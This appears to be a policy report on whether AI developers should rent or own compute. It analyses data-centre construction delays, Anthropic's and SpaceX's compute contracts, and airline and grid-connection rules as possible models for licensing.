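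CoreWeave agreed to buy this supplier, Core Scientific, in a merger announced in July 2025, but the deal had fallen through by November, when Core Scientific was still bringing capacity online (Structure Research's *Core Scientific reports 3Q25 results* (2025)). Ownership would have let CoreWeave direct the redesign and decide which building to finish first. It would not have prevented the delays caused by rain, and CoreWeave would have acquired the same inexperienced builder. Knuhtsen and colleagues think an experienced operator would have allowed for most of these problems in its schedule, which would have made the promised date later without getting the building finished any sooner.

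### New Jersey: quick and late

Nebius, another AI cloud company, hired the developer DataOne to build a 300 MW campus in New Jersey. DataOne had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025 it promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Knuhtsen and colleagues compared these promises with company statements and satellite images. The first 25 MW arrived around October and was probably still the only capacity running in mid-December. The full 50 MW building was ready in January or February 2026.

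Late deliveries from a few suppliers caused two months of the delay. The walls and roof then went up quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer. Nebius might have had some of the same trouble if it had built the site itself, since it would have needed the same equipment and installers.

SemiAnalysis gives no figures showing who bore the loss. Nebius couldn't sell computing from the building until it was ready, and its customers had to wait or look elsewhere. Any compensation would depend on contracts that are not public.

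The building took 10 or 11 months, which SemiAnalysis still considers very fast. A data centre developer that promised 18 months and took 17 would have been on time, but its customer would have waited half a year longer. A licensing authority that judged applicants by how often their suppliers were late would reward cautious promises, whether or not they delivered computing capacity sooner.

### New Mexico: no gas, no power

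Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is the largest of the three sites. STACK Infrastructure is developing the campus, Oracle will own the hardware, and OpenAI will use it. Epoch AI puts the campus's planned size at 2.2 GW. The site was to generate its own electricity from gas, which avoids the queue for a grid connection but requires air-quality permits and a pipeline.

The developers applied for two power plants with caps of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the 250 tons at which a plant counts as a major source of pollution. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, with about 7,155 public comments to consider, the officials postponed their decision to July and ordered a hearing.

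Oracle withdrew the turbine applications in April and proposed fuel cells that would emit only about 37 tons. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the state had refused to let the pipeline cross public land. Staff at the federal energy regulator had also objected that the pipeline lacked a historic-preservation approval, and in May the regulator opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029, whereas Oracle said in June that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

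In September Oracle warned its partners that the power might be late but kept its official start date, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어*. The Week describes the warning as a force majeure notice, which a company uses to claim that an event outside its control excuses it from a contract. If the claim succeeded, the companies Oracle would otherwise have had to pay would bear some of the cost of the delay, but OpenAI would go without the capacity either way.

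Ownership would probably have made little difference here. SemiAnalysis believes that an Oracle subsidiary had signed the pipeline agreement, so the company that needed the gas was already dealing directly with the supplier. The obstacle was permission to build, which landowners and tenants both need. A more experienced developer might have applied to build one large power plant from the start, or chosen a site with a pipeline.

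### Late sites that companies built for themselves

Large companies have had similar trouble with their own projects. According to The Week, Google had to stop work on two data centres in Finland in 2026 after local protests led to an environmental review, and permitting delays have put a Microsoft project in Michigan in doubt. As in New Mexico, the authorities in Finland stopped construction, and Google's money and experience didn't prevent it.

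Neither case has as detailed a record of promised and actual dates as Denton, so they can't show whether self-built sites are late less often. Self-built delays are also easier to hide. At Denton, the landlord and the tenant both reported to investors, so either could reveal a delay. A company building for itself can move an internal deadline without telling anyone. Latitude Media reports that Amazon and Meta don't share their construction timelines. QTS, a developer that leases to others, does publish the status of its projects. About a quarter of its pipeline of nearly 5 GW was due to open by the end of 2025 but was still under construction after that. Leased projects may therefore dominate the list of known delays partly because more companies have to report on them.

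### Which delays ownership could prevent

Ownership can help with coordination. The executives in AlixPartners' survey said that coordinating materials, labour and design changes was a more fundamental difficulty than a shortage of any single part. At Denton the companies had to redesign the building because the chips had changed, and a developer that controlled both the building and the chips could have settled the design without negotiating with a landlord. It could also have moved workers and chillers to the building it needed most urgently, whereas a landlord with several tenants may have other priorities.

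Suppliers can also run out of money. By October 2026 borrowing had become more expensive for the smaller cloud companies, and CoreWeave's shares fell by almost a quarter in one week. Anthropic could reportedly end its contract with Nscale if Nscale failed to finance its West Virginia site or missed the deadline, but Anthropic would then have to find the chips elsewhere. A developer that paid for its own site would avoid this risk only if it had the money. Alphabet has enough, but OpenAI, which had postponed its share sale, would have to borrow from some of the investors who had become nervous about its suppliers.

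Money also helps companies get equipment sooner. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that manufacturers such as Hitachi Energy and GE Vernova have sold their main lines of electrical equipment three to four years ahead, and that buyers pay in advance to hold a slot. One small transformer part, the tap-changer bushing, takes three to five years to arrive. A rich company can order early for a building it owns or, as a tenant, do the same for its landlord, as CoreWeave did when it funded Core Scientific's work, but in both cases it must still wait for the transformers to be made.

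The other main causes have little to do with ownership. CIO Dive quotes Gordon Dolven, research director for data centres at the property company CBRE, as saying that power and electrical equipment are still the main reason for construction delays. Grid connections now take seven to ten years in several American cities. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that local opposition is growing too, and that setbacks to construction in the first three months of 2026 already exceeded those in all of 2025. Electricians and pipe fitters are scarce on sites of every kind.

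Each of the three leased sites lacked either a finished building or its power supply. A rule requiring developers to own their chips would not have opened any of the sites sooner.

A stricter rule, requiring developers to build the data centres as well, could make delays more common, because OpenAI and Anthropic would become first-time builders, the group with the worst record. They could hire experienced contractors, but they would then depend on contracts again. SemiAnalysis considers a project reasonably safe once it has at least two of land, a source of power and approved permits. An authority could check for these at a leased site as easily as at one the applicant owned.

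### Spreading the risk among suppliers

A developer that rents can divide its order among several companies. Suppose it needs a certain amount of capacity by January and each site has a 10% chance of being late. With one site, it has a 10% chance of receiving nothing on time. With a quarter of the capacity at each of four sites, and delays that are independent of each other:

Chance that all four are late: 0.1⁴ = 0.0001, or 0.01%

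Chance that at least one is late: 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, or 34%

The developer is much less likely to have no capacity on time, but more than three times as likely to have some delay. On average, 10% of its capacity is late in both cases. CoreWeave's chief executive made a similar point about Denton when he told analysts that the problem affected one of the company's 32 data centres (SiliconANGLE (2025)). If 32 sites each had an independent 10% chance of being late, at least one would be late about 97% of the time.

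The calculation changes a great deal when the sites have a problem in common. Imagine a 5% chance that a shortage of transformers delays all four. To keep each site's total risk at 10%, the chance of a separate delay when there is no shortage must be about 5.3%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10

Chance that all four are late: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴ ≈ 5%

Chance that at least one is late: 1 − 0.95 × 0.947⁴ ≈ 23%

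| | One site | Four independent sites | Four sites with a shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some capacity late | 10% | 34% | 23% |
| At least half late | 10% | 5% | 6% |
| All capacity late | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Average share late | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each site is as reliable as before, but losing every site has become about 500 times more likely. The 5% is only an illustration, but shared risks are common. Four suppliers may be waiting for transformers from the same factory or gas from the same pipeline, or they may all have to redesign their buildings when Nvidia changes its chips. A list of four suppliers is therefore poor evidence of safety unless an authority also knows which risks their sites share.

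An owner can also spread its sites, and hyperscalers often hold land in several places so that they can move a project when one location fails. But an owner can't so easily spread the risk of its own bad management or shortage of money, which would affect all four sites at once. Renting from four companies reduces those risks, though transformers and permits remain a problem either way.

The benefit also depends on what the developer wants to do. Serving users and running small experiments can go ahead at whichever sites are open, so one late site out of four does not stop this work. A training run that needs all of the chips together must wait for the last site, and its chance of a late start rises from 10% with one supplier to 34% with four independent suppliers.

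## Anthropic and SpaceX: a developer that rents and a developer that owns

Anthropic rents nearly all its compute from many suppliers, while SpaceX owns most of the machines its AI laboratory uses. Both companies sold shares to the public in 2026, SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November, which required them to describe their compute and its risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. The filings overlap because SpaceX has become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers.

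### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic had $54.6 billion of non-cancelable computing agreements at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). In its amended filing of November 2, 2026, its commitments came to $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Part of the increase comes from counting leased equipment, which the 2025 figure left out.

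An amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 30, 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That is only about 8% of the total, and the remaining payments run to 2045. It is still more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace:

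$16.96 billion × 4 = $67.8 billion

Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, before it sold any shares to the public, so it could pay the next year's compute bill from savings. Whether it can pay later bills depends on how fast its revenue grows.

About 80% of the $518 billion in an earlier draft of the prospectus was firmly committed, but that share may not hold for the $900.9 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that the draft and later estimates used different reporting bases. Anthropic also continued to sign and amend agreements with very different exit terms.

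The table shows the agreements Anthropic named in its October filing, as Tom's Hardware listed them. They add up to between $782 billion and $807 billion. Some of the amounts are minimums, while others are maximums or estimates.

| Supplier | Chips | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only on default |
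| TPU providers, including Google | Google TPUs | $125–150 billion | Delivery in 2028–2031 | Not stated |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | After a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | Amazon's Trainium and others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | After a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
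| Microsoft | Nvidia | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | After an unfixed serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver |
| Nscale | Nvidia | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | After missed delivery or availability targets, or an unfixed serious breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | For $34.9 billion, if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time; otherwise after missed milestones or an unfixed serious breach |
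| AMD | AMD | Over $20 billion expected | First capacity in 2027 | After a serious breach that AMD fails to fix |

Anthropic depends on fewer chip sources than it has suppliers. About half of the money is for Google's TPUs, and just under a third is for Nvidia's chips. Broadcom produces the TPUs, so a manufacturing problem there could delay the Broadcom leases, the Google contract and the later TPU deliveries all at once.

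Anthropic has some protection because it has written software that distributes its work across all four makes of chip, according to UA.News. If one supplier failed, Anthropic could move the work to another supplier's machines, provided they had spare capacity. They often wouldn't, since Anthropic also told investors that customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute.

### Suppliers that might not deliver

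Anthropic warned investors that suppliers might curtail, reprice or terminate its compute. It also listed delays in connecting power because of permits, lawsuits, broken supply chains, and shortages of chips and data-centre equipment. Most of these risks would be just as serious for a company that builds its own compute.

A developer that rents compute risks its supplier running out of money, and Anthropic's contract with Nscale shows how far a customer can protect itself. Tom's Hardware lists Anthropic's right to leave if Nscale misses targets, but not its reported right to leave if Nscale can't finance the site. A supplier that can't pay for its building will miss the delivery date anyway, so the main benefit of a financing clause would be letting Anthropic look for other chips as soon as the loan fell through, instead of after the deadline.

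Because Anthropic pays only on delivery, its financial loss would be limited if the site failed, but it would still have to replace up to $44.6 billion of capacity when it is already short of compute.

Suppliers may also have interests that conflict with their customers'. Reuters reports that Amazon and Google supply compute to Anthropic, compete with it, and handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales through their cloud marketplaces, so they can see its prices and commercial terms. Anthropic warned that this information could influence how they allocate compute, and that relying on so few partners could create conflicts of interest.

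Amazon and Google also have strong reasons to keep supplying Anthropic. Each owned a stake worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's share sale, and each expects at least $110 billion in payments under its contract. Either company would put its stake and those payments at risk if it cut off Anthropic to help its own laboratory. These incentives are much weaker for SpaceX, which was not among the six suppliers and partners that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

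Broadcom has gone furthest in tying its own fortunes to Anthropic's. Besides the leases that Apollo's investors financed, a second deal, worth $63 billion, has banks and the investment firm Blackstone funding a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, Broadcom will make up the difference if Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount. Suppose Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding, and the equipment sold for $20 billion:

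0.725 × $40 billion = $29 billion

$29 billion − $20 billion = $9 billion from Broadcom

$40 billion − $29 billion = $11 billion lost by the lenders

Both Broadcom and the lenders would therefore lose heavily if Anthropic failed. In a separate agreement, Broadcom lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of lease payments by issuing notes, a form of debt. The notes carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may also be able to convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. This borrowing is expensive, but it would let Anthropic keep its machines through a bad year.

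This security leaves Anthropic less free to choose its chips. Broadcom, Google and AMD have each tied some of their funding to Anthropic's use of their equipment. Anthropic told investors that money from the share sale could give it more choice. It could also buy some chips outright, but the rent on the Broadcom leases alone, before interest, is more than the cash it held in September.

### How xAI became an owner

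SpaceX's AI laboratory, then called xAI, at first rented its compute, training Grok 2 on about 24,000 H100s from Oracle's cloud. The two companies discussed a much larger contract, but in July 2024 Musk announced that xAI would build the cluster for Grok 3 itself. He said that a late entrant could catch up only by moving faster than everyone else, and that xAI could not depend on another company for its speed. His reasoning is close to Williamson's argument that owners can adapt more easily.

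SpaceX built Colossus 1 and 2 very quickly. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the first cluster of Colossus 1 came online in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus 2 in 91. According to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026), Colossus 1 started with 100,000 Nvidia chips and had about 200,000 within months.

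SpaceX compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW data centre on undeveloped land. The comparison favours Colossus 1, because xAI installed it in an existing factory and didn't have to build the outer structure. The times also cover only the first cluster at each site, which came well before the site reached its present size. Even so, xAI was fast. Nebius's New Jersey building, which SemiAnalysis considered quick, took 10 or 11 months.

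Ownership probably helped, since xAI could decide to use a factory and start at once. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Meta also builds for itself and its projects took longer on average than the industry's. xAI also took risks that a more cautious owner would have avoided, especially over electricity. It ran gas turbines in Memphis because the grid could not supply enough power in time. Environmental groups complained that it was operating as many as 35 turbines without the required permits, and the county health department approved 15 of them in July 2025.

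SpaceX says in the filing that owning its infrastructure "eliminates external bottlenecks", but its own list of risks contradicts this. It depends on other companies for key components, and its AI business needs power, water, processors and telecommunications services that could all run short. SpaceX buys its chips from Nvidia, as its competitors do. It hopes to make some itself through Terafab, a project with Tesla and Intel, but as of June it had agreed only on a general framework with Tesla, with no settled timetable or budget for any particular project.

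A developer that owns its compute also has to pay for it early. SpaceX's AI division had capital expenditure of $12.7 billion in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, when its revenue was $818 million. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, had about twice as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of the year. The two kinds of spending aren't equivalent, because SpaceX still had its machines in 2026, while Anthropic had to keep paying rent. But renting let Anthropic use a large fleet without first raising the money to buy it.

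### Why the owner had machines to let

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The agreement soon grew to about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. SpaceX presented this to investors as a way to earn money from part of its capacity while keeping enough for Grok, and it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

Another reason for the rental was that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Signals took too long to travel between the sites, and the chips did not match. A single training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so either problem can make a distant site nearly useless for the run.

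Anthropic needed chips immediately. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's capacity from Amazon and Google could not come online fast enough to meet demand. Anthropic raised the usage limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, as soon as it had the SpaceX agreement. Building a site, even in SpaceX's record time of 91 days, would have taken longer than renting one that was already running.

SpaceX also rents capacity to others. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), the start-up Reflection AI pays $150 million a month for chips in Colossus 2, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Google can end its own agreement on 90 days' notice from 2027, although Musk says Google wants more capacity (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026).

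At full delivery the three customers would pay SpaceX about $4.2 billion a month, but all of them could leave during 2027. An owner, like a renter, is therefore exposed to cancellation. Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* describes this risk as a long-lived asset set against short, cancellable demand. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily rent Anthropic's capacity to someone else because frontier compute was scarce. That was a fair answer in June 2026, but customers are most likely to leave when compute is plentiful, and SpaceX would then find them much harder to replace.

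### An agreement that keeps changing

The best-known terms of the Anthropic agreement, $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 with a right for either side to leave on 90 days' notice, are now out of date. SpaceX's May 20 filing, quoted by Willison (2026), mentioned no waiting period before the parties could give notice, but the June filing added one of three months. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares these terms with those Anthropic disclosed in October.

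| Filing | Monthly payment | When either side can first give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, May 20 | $1.25 billion | No waiting period mentioned |
| SpaceX, June 3 | $1.25 billion | After three months |
| Anthropic, October 26 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery, expected in December | January 2027 for some capacity, March 2027 for the rest |

In late May, Musk gave yet another description, calling the agreement a 180-day lease in a post quoted in CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic*. He said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had wanted the short term because it might need the machines back. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been counting the notice period.

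Under the October terms, the agreements could end in April and May 2027 at the earliest. A licensing authority that relied on a developer's original contract would have had the wrong price, amount and exit date within six months. It would need to see the contract and every amendment, because SpaceX has not published the agreements, and it argued to the SEC that it did not have to.

The 90-day exit affects a surprisingly large part of Anthropic's supply. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 58% of its revenue in the same quarter:

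0.58 × $16.96 billion = $9.8 billion

$5.03 billion ÷ $9.8 billion ≈ 51%

If the identification is right, about half of Anthropic's compute bill went to a competitor that could soon end the contract on 90 days' notice. That may not equal half of its computing, because the two companies may record payments at different times and SpaceX's chips may cost more than others. Still, the 80% figure from the draft prospectus could be misleading, because although most of Anthropic's long-term commitments were firm, many of the machines it was using in 2026 came under its shortest contract.

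### What a developer can plan on 90 days' notice

A 90-day notice period is long enough to finish a good deal of work. If each of the 325,000 chips performed like an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak rate, together they could do:

325,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ = 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations per second

1.3 × 10²⁰ × 90 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10²⁷ operations

That is ten times the threshold in the American frontier AI laws. The figure for a single training run would be lower, because the chips are at two sites and Anthropic needs many of them to serve customers. Still, Anthropic could probably complete a large run already under way when it received notice. It could also run short experiments and use the chips to meet a surge in demand.

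It could not safely plan next year's model around them, or promise customers a level of service that depended on them. Anthropic buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if SpaceX took back the chips and Anthropic had to order replacements in the usual way, it would be short of compute for most of a year or longer:

12 − 3 = 9 months

18 − 3 = 15 months

Anthropic might fill the gap sooner by finding another owner with idle machines, as it did in May. But SpaceX is most likely to want its chips back when compute is scarce, and other owners will then have none to spare. Musk has promised a "reasonable off-ramp" if this happens. The promise is informal, like those airlines make to their regional partners, but SpaceX has a strong reason to keep it while Anthropic pays about $37 billion a year. The promise would be less reliable if SpaceX decided it needed the chips to save Grok.

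A long take-or-pay contract has the opposite strengths. Google has to supply Anthropic until July 2033, and Anthropic can plan several generations of models on that basis. It also has to pay if it turns out not to need the chips. Suppose a developer rents capacity for $1 billion a month and its business collapses after two years. Under a seven-year take-or-pay contract it would owe for the remaining 60 months, while under a 90-day contract it would owe for three:

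60 × $1 billion = $60 billion

3 × $1 billion = $3 billion

Too many firm contracts could therefore bankrupt a developer, and a licensing authority concerned with continuity would also have to consider that risk. Anthropic's mix of firm and flexible contracts is sensible in this respect. Its contracts with Google and Amazon provide a base of compute that it expects to need anyway, and it can end its SpaceX contract if growth slows. The weakness is that the flexible part has become so large.

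Owning compute is like having a take-or-pay contract in that SpaceX has already spent the money, whether or not it needs the machines. But SpaceX can rent them to a competitor, as it did with Colossus 1. A developer with a take-or-pay contract could do the same only if its supplier allowed it.

### OpenAI's position between them

Like Anthropic, OpenAI rents compute, but it has more influence over what its suppliers build. In late 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and it reportedly committed about $300 billion to Oracle. Several of Oracle's sites, including those in Shackelford County and New Mexico, are campuses intended entirely for OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed with Broadcom to develop 10 GW of chips designed by OpenAI.

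This gives OpenAI some of an owner's control over the design of its machines, though Oracle holds title to the hardware at those sites. OpenAI still can't change plans as freely as an owner could once construction has started, and the delays at Denton and the power problems in New Mexico affect OpenAI whatever chips it designs.

### Comparing the models

Anthropic, which rents its compute, had better models than SpaceX in late 2026. In October Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, judged that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 55% of business spending on language model APIs and OpenAI 31%, according to Observer. That leaves 14% for all other developers, including SpaceXAI. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and based its figures partly on a survey, so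 the exact shares may be wrong, but the gap is large.

None of this shows that renting produces better models, because Anthropic and SpaceXAI differ in too many other ways. Anthropic is older and had more compute at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI has lost all of its co-founders except Musk, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*, and those departures could easily matter more than who owned the chips.

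The models' success may also explain the companies' contracts, rather than the other way round. Claude became so popular that Anthropic ran out of compute and had to rent more in a hurry. If more people had wanted Grok, SpaceX might have had no spare machines to offer.

Including all five developers in Epoch AI's estimates hardly helps. If ownership made no difference, the two that rent, OpenAI and Anthropic, would still have the two best models by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five. The five companies also differ in staff, money and experience.

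It would be better to follow one developer as it switches between renting and owning compute, as Lederman and Forbes proposed for airlines. xAI made such a switch when it left Oracle's cloud, but it also went from about 24,000 chips to 100,000, so any improvement from Grok 2 to Grok 3 could have come from the extra chips.

Colossus 1 allows a small comparison of the two developers on the same machines. SpaceX struggled to combine the site with its other data centres, whereas Anthropic apparently put it to use immediately. Anthropic may have had more suitable work for it, since serving customers doesn't require distant sites to act as one machine.

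## Aircraft and grid connections: entry rules that ask for control of an input

Aviation authorities require airlines to prove that they have an aircraft before flying, and grid regulators require power station developers to prove that they have land before connecting to the grid. Both accept a lease as proof. Aviation authorities want to know who is responsible for a flight, while grid regulators want to keep out projects that nobody will build.

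### Europe: an aircraft without somebody else's crew

An airline based in the EU needs an operating licence under *Regulation (EC) No 1008/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008). To get one, it must hold a safety certificate called an air operator certificate and own or dry-lease at least one aircraft.

A dry lease ordinarily supplies an aircraft without a crew, and a wet lease supplies both. Regulation (EC) No 1008/2008 defines them by whose certificate covers the flights. Under a dry lease it is that of the airline taking the aircraft, and under a wet lease it is that of the airline providing it. An applicant with only wet-leased aircraft would therefore have no flights under its own certificate, which is probably why wet leases don't count towards the first aircraft.

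Once it has a licence, the airline can add wet-leased aircraft registered in the EU quite freely, although it needs prior approval under aviation safety law. For wet-leased aircraft registered elsewhere, it must show that they meet equivalent safety standards. It must also have one of three reasons, unless an international agreement provides otherwise:

- an exceptional need, for up to seven months, renewable once;
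- seasonal demand that it can't reasonably meet with aircraft registered in the EU;
- operational difficulties, for only as long as they last.

According to the preamble, in the copy published by the British aviation regulator, CAA (2021), the limits are meant to prevent excessive use of foreign aircraft. The limits may change, as the European Commission consulted on revising the Regulation until November 2025, according to CMS's *European Commission public consultation on the revision of the Regulation* (2025). ERA (2026), which represents regional airlines, included wet leasing in its response.

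### The United States: six months of exclusive use

The American rule covers commuter airlines and on-demand operators such as air taxis. Under section 135.25 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Aircraft requirements*, each operator must have exclusive use of at least one aircraft. It can own the aircraft or have a written agreement giving it "sole possession, control, and use" for at least six consecutive months. If that aircraft is unsuitable for another kind of service the operator offers, the operator needs only a written agreement making a suitable one available.

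The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets "exclusive" strictly. In a 2012 letter, FAA lawyers advised that an aircraft shared by two operators was not exclusive to either. They cited a 1990 ruling that an operator could not lend its aircraft to another air taxi company even for a day when it had no flights scheduled.

A year later a lawyer asked about an operator whose only exclusive-use aircraft belonged to someone who wanted to fly it occasionally. FAA (2013) replied that the operator would not have exclusive use if the owner did so. The operator itself could use the aircraft for other purposes. This operator could therefore meet the test only if the owner gave up the ordinary right to fly their own aircraft.

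The 2013 letter describes exclusive use as a critical part of operational control, meaning authority over how flights are run. If several companies could use the same aircraft, the FAA would find it harder to tell who was responsible for its condition and its pilots. A lease can satisfy the rule because it can transfer that responsibility completely. FAA guidance updated in January 2026 requires leases to include the wording on sole possession, control and use.

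The European and American rules do little to protect continuity of supply. An airline can satisfy either rule with one suitable aircraft, even if it could lose the rest of its fleet next month. Airlines' decisions about which regional partners to buy, and the delays that followed, are better evidence about continuity.

### The aircraft test applied to a cluster

A compute version of the American rule would require a developer to have exclusive use of one large cluster for at least six months, as owner or tenant. The hard part is deciding how large. One small aeroplane is enough to start an air taxi company, but one server can't train a frontier model. About 16,000 H100s could reach the 10²⁶ operations in American frontier laws in 180 days, so a cluster of that size is a reasonable minimum. At $5 per H100-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, six months would cost:

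16,000 × $5 × 24 hours × 180 days ≈ $346 million

Leading developers spend far more than this, but a new company might have to raise the money before it knew whether it would get a licence. Each month the regulator spent on the application would then cost the company about $58 million in idle chips.

The FAA's *General Requirements for Certification* sensibly avoids this problem by letting an applicant begin with a letter of intent to buy or lease an aircraft. The agency won't complete the certification until the applicant has the aircraft. A compute regulator could likewise examine a developer's safety plans first and ask for the signed contract at the end.

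Strict exclusivity would rule out some chips that developers might want to count, such as those a cloud company uses to run a developer's models for its own customers. A cluster would also fail if its owner used its idle machines at night. The rule would still be only a modest burden for a large developer, which would need just one qualifying cluster and could share the others.

The European rule is harder to apply to compute. A cloud company's staff maintain the machines, so a cloud service resembles a wet lease more than a dry one. A developer that used only cloud services would fail a literal version of the European test. Racks that a developer leases and runs itself are closer to a dry lease. CoreWeave's "bare metal" contract with OpenAI falls somewhere between the two.

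However, the reason for excluding wet leases doesn't apply well to cloud computing. In a wet lease, the supplier's pilots fly the plane under the supplier's certificate. A cloud company's technicians replace broken parts, but they don't choose the training data, test the model or decide when to release it. The developer remains responsible for those decisions, which would be the main concern of a safety licence. A regulator could accept the cloud service and check that the contract settled the remaining questions, such as who protects the weights and who can stop a training run.

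In a closer parallel to the European limits on foreign wet leases, a government could let a developer use machines in a country with weaker security rules only if the supplier met equivalent standards, and only for a temporary surge in demand.

Supply also differs greatly between the two industries. An airline that can't agree with one aircraft owner can usually approach others, and a leased plane can fly to its new operator. Large clusters have few owners and stay where they are. The owner of a dry-leased aircraft need not be an airline, whereas several companies that rent out clusters compete with their customers. An exclusive-use rule that barely weakens an air taxi company's bargaining position could greatly weaken an AI developer's, because the developer's suppliers would know that it needed a contract to keep its licence.

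### Site control for power stations

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between American states, adopted its rule for a different purpose. By the end of 2022, developers had filed more than 10,000 requests to connect power stations and batteries to the grid, totaling over 2,000 GW. Most would never operate, judging by earlier requests. Less than 25% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2017 reached commercial operation in every region, and in some the share was as low as 8%.

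Speculative requests delay serious ones because grid operators study how each new power station will affect the network. If a large project withdraws, the operator may have to repeat the study for the others and divide the cost of new equipment among fewer companies. Order No. 2023 replaced the first-come, first-served queue with group studies and required each applicant to prove "site control".

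FERC's *Improvements to Generator Interconnection Procedures and Agreements* (2024), which answers objections to the order, defines site control as an exclusive right to build and operate the power station on the land for its expected life. An applicant can demonstrate site control by showing that it owns the land, leases it or has a right to develop it. An option to buy or lease the land also counts, as does any other document that clearly proves an exclusive right to occupy it. According to a FERC explainer, the applicant must have rights to 90% of the site when it applies and to all of it when it signs the agreement for the final, detailed study.

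Clean-energy trade groups objected to the requirement that the right last for the life of the plant. They said developers normally sign a lease for an initial period of less than ten years, which they can extend once construction is about to start. FERC refused to accept documents covering a shorter term, because a dispute over an expired lease could stop the plant and make the grid less reliable.

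Another group asked for more freedom to pay a deposit when land was difficult to obtain, as it often is for batteries in dense cities. FERC replied that a deposit does not show that the applicant has an exclusive right to the site. It allows a deposit instead of site control only where laws or regulations prevent an applicant from getting the land rights in time. FERC was therefore flexible about the type of land right but would not normally accept money instead.

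FERC was less demanding about the rest of the project. Some power producers wanted it to require proof of rights to the land for the line that connects the plant to the grid, but FERC applied the test only to the plant itself, partly because companies may not know the line's route until late in the process. A developer with a contract for racks could similarly lack rights to the building and its power if the contract doesn't cover them.

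### Texas and the 474 GW queue

Texas faces the same problem with customers that want to use power. Data-centre developers often request connections at several sites and then choose the cheapest or quickest, according to Mondaq, and the extra requests distort the state's demand forecasts. By August 2026, requests to ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, had reached 474 GW.

Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, enacted in 2025, applies to new or expanded sites that would use more than a threshold set at 75 MW unless regulators choose a lower one. The customer must:

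- show site control through ownership, a lease or another legal interest that the state's utility commission accepts;
- pay at least $100,000 for an initial study;
- make a financial commitment towards the transmission lines it will need;
- disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one.

The law also requires customers to curtail their power use at times. Most large sites connected after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce their supply when ERCOT orders blackouts to protect the grid. In an emergency, ERCOT can tell a site to run its backup generators or use less power if those generators can meet at least half its demand.

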